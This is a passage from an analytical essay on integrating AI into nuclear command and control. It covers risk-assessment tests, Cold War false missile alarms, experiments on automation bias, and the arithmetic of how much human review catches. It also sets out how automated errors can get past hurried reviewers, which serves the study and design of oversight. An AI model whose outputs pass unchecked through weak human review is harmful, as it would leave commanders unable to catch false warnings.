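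Sorting by consequence gets closer to what people fear. Saltini's threshold is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic results. The pump program probably passes, since a president with one fewer option still has other forces and can choose to wait. But it is hard to know where to stop tracing the effects. With enough bad luck, almost any error could contribute to a catastrophe, so a reviewer who traces every possible effect will approve nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. The word "directly" makes the test usable, but it would also exempt the bomber count from that oversight, because several people stand between the pump and the president.

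A third test, proposed by both Lin and the federation's 2025 workshop, is whether people have time to check the output before anyone acts on it. For the bombers, that depends on how busy the mechanics are. On average, the number of bombers wrongly listed as unfit equals the number of false flags per day times the days needed to clear each one. If the program raises one false flag a day and mechanics clear it in six hours, the average is a quarter of a bomber. If a crisis creates a backlog and clearing takes four days, the average is four. The program therefore passes the test in peacetime but fails it in a crisis, when the count matters most, even though its error rate is the same.

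Risk scoring tries to combine such considerations. Saltini would assess the model's characteristics, its place within or next to NC3, and the degree of human control and backup. She gives no numbers, but suppose each factor scores from 1 for low risk to 3 for high. The pump program might score 1 because its model is simple and 2 because it sits next to NC3. If mechanics confirm every flag before the status changes, it scores 1 for control, for a total of 4. If the flags change the status automatically, it scores 3 for control, for a total of 6. The score therefore reflects how the program is connected to NC3, which the label "maintenance" doesn't show.

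However, adding the scores can mislead. A language model that drafts training manuals might score 3 for unreliability, 1 for its distance from NC3 and 2 for occasional review. Its total would also be 6, although a bad manual is much easier to correct than a false count during a crisis. Saltini says the factors interact, which is a reason not to add them. Her threshold could be used to rule out a system whatever its total.

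Su and colleagues suggest risk levels modelled on the European Union's AI Act, a civilian law that puts stricter requirements on riskier uses. Broad levels avoid the false precision of a score. But officials would still have to assign the pump program to a level, and they would choose the lowest if they went by the purpose written in its contract.

The time test separates the harmless version of the bomber example from the harmful one better than the other tests do, and reviewers can apply it without predicting how a war might start. Its weakness is that the answer changes with the workload. A force could address this by ruling in peacetime that a flag never changes the status report until someone has inspected the aircraft, however long the backlog. The report would then show 20 bombers, with four awaiting inspection, and planners would keep the third option with a warning attached. Sorting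 systems by function is still useful as a first step, because nobody has time to trace every spare part.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that a military could establish. Shanahan asks for studies of how AI in conventional and nuclear systems might influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely paths to the most dangerous. For maintenance, such a study would list each repair-record entry that feeds a status report and note whether a person or a program passes it on. Long's low rating looks right if a mechanic always inspects a bomber before its status changes, but Shanahan's concern is justified wherever flags pass automatically into the planners' software.

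Investigators could compare past status reports with what mechanics later found, and count how often a wrong figure changed an option. Reports from before the program was in use would give the human error rate needed for Long's comparison.

An exercise could test the path. Organisers would secretly mark four sound bombers as unfit and check whether the false count reached the options briefing. In other runs, a clerk would enter the same error by hand, to compare the program with the older procedure. If no false count got through in 59 independent runs, organisers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 20 such errors would get through under those conditions. They could feasibly carry out 59 runs, but not the number needed to prove a warning system reliable. Some runs would need overworked mechanics and rushed staff, because a calm exercise would be weak evidence of what would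 happen in a crisis.

Even if a staff passed such a test, part of Shanahan's argument would still hold. He calls exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation captures all of nuclear command in a real crisis. A staff that reliably catches four false entries in the test might still miss them when a faulty intelligence summary arrives in the same hour and seems to explain why the bombers are grounded. Neither he nor Long cites a test of this kind, and a government that ran one would have good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could learn from them which records to falsify.

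## Whether a human check makes AI advice safe

The officers who want AI to advise nuclear commanders promise that a person will review its output, and they expect that person to catch its mistakes. Sceptics expect that a reviewer with a few minutes and no way to check the output will approve whatever is on the screen. The dispute already matters in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The paper also warns that faster work may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

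Both sides can draw on the false alarms of the Cold War, in which machines reported attacks and people did not believe them.

### False alarms that people rejected

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the report's certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up its own signal reflected from the rising Moon. It had correctly detected a large object coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared, but the system's designers had not thought of the Moon. Engineers fixed the problem within weeks.

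According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, the NORAD commander on the spot asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York, at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to bomb its own leader. The story may have been embellished over time, since Wright notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others near panic. If the story is true, the decisive fact was Khrushchev's location, which came from outside the warning system, and a program that received only radar data could not have used it.

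The false alarm of 9 November 1979 began when software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers and its output somehow reached the live warning display. Many accounts instead blame a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake, an explanation that National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault. A later release by the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the attack appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. But all four had received the same false data, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

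Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The satellites had not confirmed any launch after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident no attack was under way. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, though by then they had an interest in defending their reputation.

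Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, described how such a warning reached the White House. Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980. Brzezinski was right to ask for confirmation, but he believed the warning until Odom told him what the other systems showed.

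On two days in June 1980, NORAD's computer sent false warnings of a missile attack. Its routine messages normally reported "000" missiles launched, but a failing 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos, so commanders saw reports of 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers could see that the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual, and they called off further action. The airborne command post for American forces in the Pacific still took off after officers had judged the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours.

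On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Ground radars could not check it for several minutes, because they could detect a missile only after it had climbed above their horizon. Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it had gone into service with known problems. He reported a false alarm. The radars later detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false warning.

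Most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, in which he said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. His decision was brave and correct, but his main argument relied on the small number of missiles. The same argument would have made the 1,400 missiles on the American display in 1979 look genuine.

How people could recognize a false alarm depended on where the fault lay. In 1979 and 1980, computers had corrupted the message or generated a false one, so anyone who checked the sensors could tell it was wrong. In 1960 and 1983, the sensors had detected something real but harmless, and people had to draw on what they knew about politics or the enemy's likely plans. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI may lack such context.

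### Why the record flatters human judgement

These alarms are a selected sample. If officers had believed one and launched, the records might not have survived, so the surviving cases would look like successes whether the check was good or bad. Chance could also produce a run of successes, since a check that missed two false alarms in every five would still catch six in a row about one time in 20.

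Secrecy also distorts the sample of known false alerts. The public did not learn of a third one, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence", which suggests that people had caught many more than historians can name. That supports the human check, but Shulman was writing because the complacency of the people handling the alerts disturbed him.

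Harold Brown, the defence secretary, concluded from the same events that automated warning might mislead from time to time, but that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information, according to a memo to Carter quoted by Time. The record cannot support that certainty. Scott Sagan pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if the alarm had come during a political crisis.

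Conventional war gives a fuller record because people survive its mistakes and can investigate them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Doubting a machine can therefore cause a disaster as well as prevent one.

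### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a program's advice even when the program has proved more reliable. Horowitz and Kahn measured how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, reacted to advice during a simplified military task. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's.

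After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

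Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among those advised by AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. These rates include changes after good advice as well as bad, so they measure how readily people changed their answers when advised, which is only part of automation bias.

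Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI program's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

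Those percentages appear to count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Even these rates may understate the danger, because they include people whose first answer was wrong and who had no right answer to give up. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started out right switched to a wrong answer roughly 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public roughly 35 per cent.

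Both groups also kept their answer after correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. Much of this was probably agreement, since many participants would already have had the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the program from participants' confidence in their own answers.

The result for cadets is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues attribute it to military education and experience with AI, though they accept that they have not proved the cause. But the two surveys took place three years apart, the cadets volunteered in return for a few bonus points, and none of them was a serving warning officer. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a system misses an attack and gives no warning.

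Participants also gave their own answer before they received any advice. In a warning centre the alert usually comes first, and an officer who starts from the machine's conclusion may find it harder to reach a different one. A language model adds another difficulty because it can give fluent reasons for a wrong recommendation, while the AI adviser in these experiments only named one of two answers.

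### The arithmetic of human review

The protection a reviewer gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. In an invented example, a tool errs once in every 1,000 uses, and a command uses it 100,000 times.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 95 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewer accepts | 5 | 60 |
| Accepted errors as a share of all uses | 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |

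Using the tool with the careful reviewer is 20 times safer than using it alone. With the hurried reviewer, who accepts 60 per cent of the tool's errors, it is less than twice as safe. Both arrangements satisfy a pledge that a person must approve the action.

A more accurate tool can let more errors through if its reviewers become less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut the tool's error rate to one in 5,000, and reviewers who almost never see a mistake accept 90 per cent of the remaining errors. An error would then get through about once in 5,600 uses, more than three times as often as with the less accurate tool and a careful reviewer.

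Calm periods can also make a weak check look reliable. If only one review in 100 is hurried, the overall rate is about one accepted error in 18,000 uses, close to the careful reviewer's rate. A commander who read the annual figures would have little reason to suspect that the check failed more than half the time under pressure.

A command can't solve this by ordering its reviewers to be suspicious, because they could also reject sound advice. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the tool's correct outputs, they would reject 999 of them while catching 95 errors. Rejecting a good route plan wastes some work, but rejecting a true warning of attack would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

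### What would make the check real

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The false alarms and experiments suggest what those safeguards would have to provide.

Someone reviewing a program's advice needs information that the program has not processed. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that decision-makers should never rely on AI alone and that warning systems should be able to work without it. When faults occurred in 1979 and 1980, officers could check the satellites and several types of radar. A U.S. Senate document of the period lists these sensors separately from the computers and command posts. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit now plans software that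 would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. It may find connections that analysts miss, but officers who see only its combined assessment cannot make the comparison that exposed the earlier faults. They should keep separate displays of each sensor's data. Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data.

AI could supply some of the independent information. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. She also suggests using AI to spot sensor readings that indicate a fault. An officer can investigate a warning that a sensor may be broken, but can't review the removal of a doubtful track if the software doesn't report it.

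Time for a human check is harder to provide. The eight minutes NORAD took in 1979 would use up more than a quarter of a 30-minute missile flight and over half of a 15-minute one. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts that a month earlier, on 3 October, a false report of a missile from a submarine off Oregon left Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Faster software cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. For the shortest attacks, a real check therefore depends on forces that can survive and retaliate later.

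The West Point results suggest that training helps people use a label that states a program's limits, if they have learned to ask how well the program was tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while the comparable public treated both alike. But the label in the experiment was unrelated to whether a given piece of advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have improved the cadets' answers. Showing uncertainty is useful only if it is accurate. The 99.9 per cent figure displayed in 1960 made a false warning more persuasive.

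Finally, the reviewer must be free to reject the AI's advice. Fear of blame discourages this, because an officer will be held responsible for overriding a correct warning but can blame the machine after approving a false one. After the June 1980 alarms, the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions. This made a specific person responsible for the decision, and forces would take no further action without it. If the computer's assessment instead stood unless somebody objected in time, a human would still be in the loop, but the assessment could take effect without anyone approving it.

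These safeguards also matter outside nuclear command. In discussing AI assessments that nobody has adequately verified, Agahi cites the American strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. If staff relied on such an assessment, approving the target was not enough without checking the intelligence behind it.

### People without AI

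Supporters of decision aids can reply that people misjudge without AI too, so the fair comparison is with staff working alone. On the invented figures, if those staff made one serious error in 5,000 decisions, a tool with a careful reviewer would produce a quarter as many errors, and the same tool with a hurried reviewer about three times as many. This is a good argument for decision aids in peacetime planning, where review can be careful, but a much weaker one for advice during an attack. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that knowledgeable users benefit. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

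A military could plant errors to test whether a false bomber count would reach the president's briefing, and also to learn whether its reviewers are careful or hurried. Some officers would review the data with the AI tool and others would review the same data without it, all under the time limits of a real attack. Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to tell a careful reviewer, who would miss about one, from a hurried reviewer, who would miss about 12. Officers look harder when they expect a test, so the errors would have to appear unannounced among routine work. They would also have to stay on a computer with no connection to the live warning display. In 1979 NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for its tests, but the request had failed for lack of funds.
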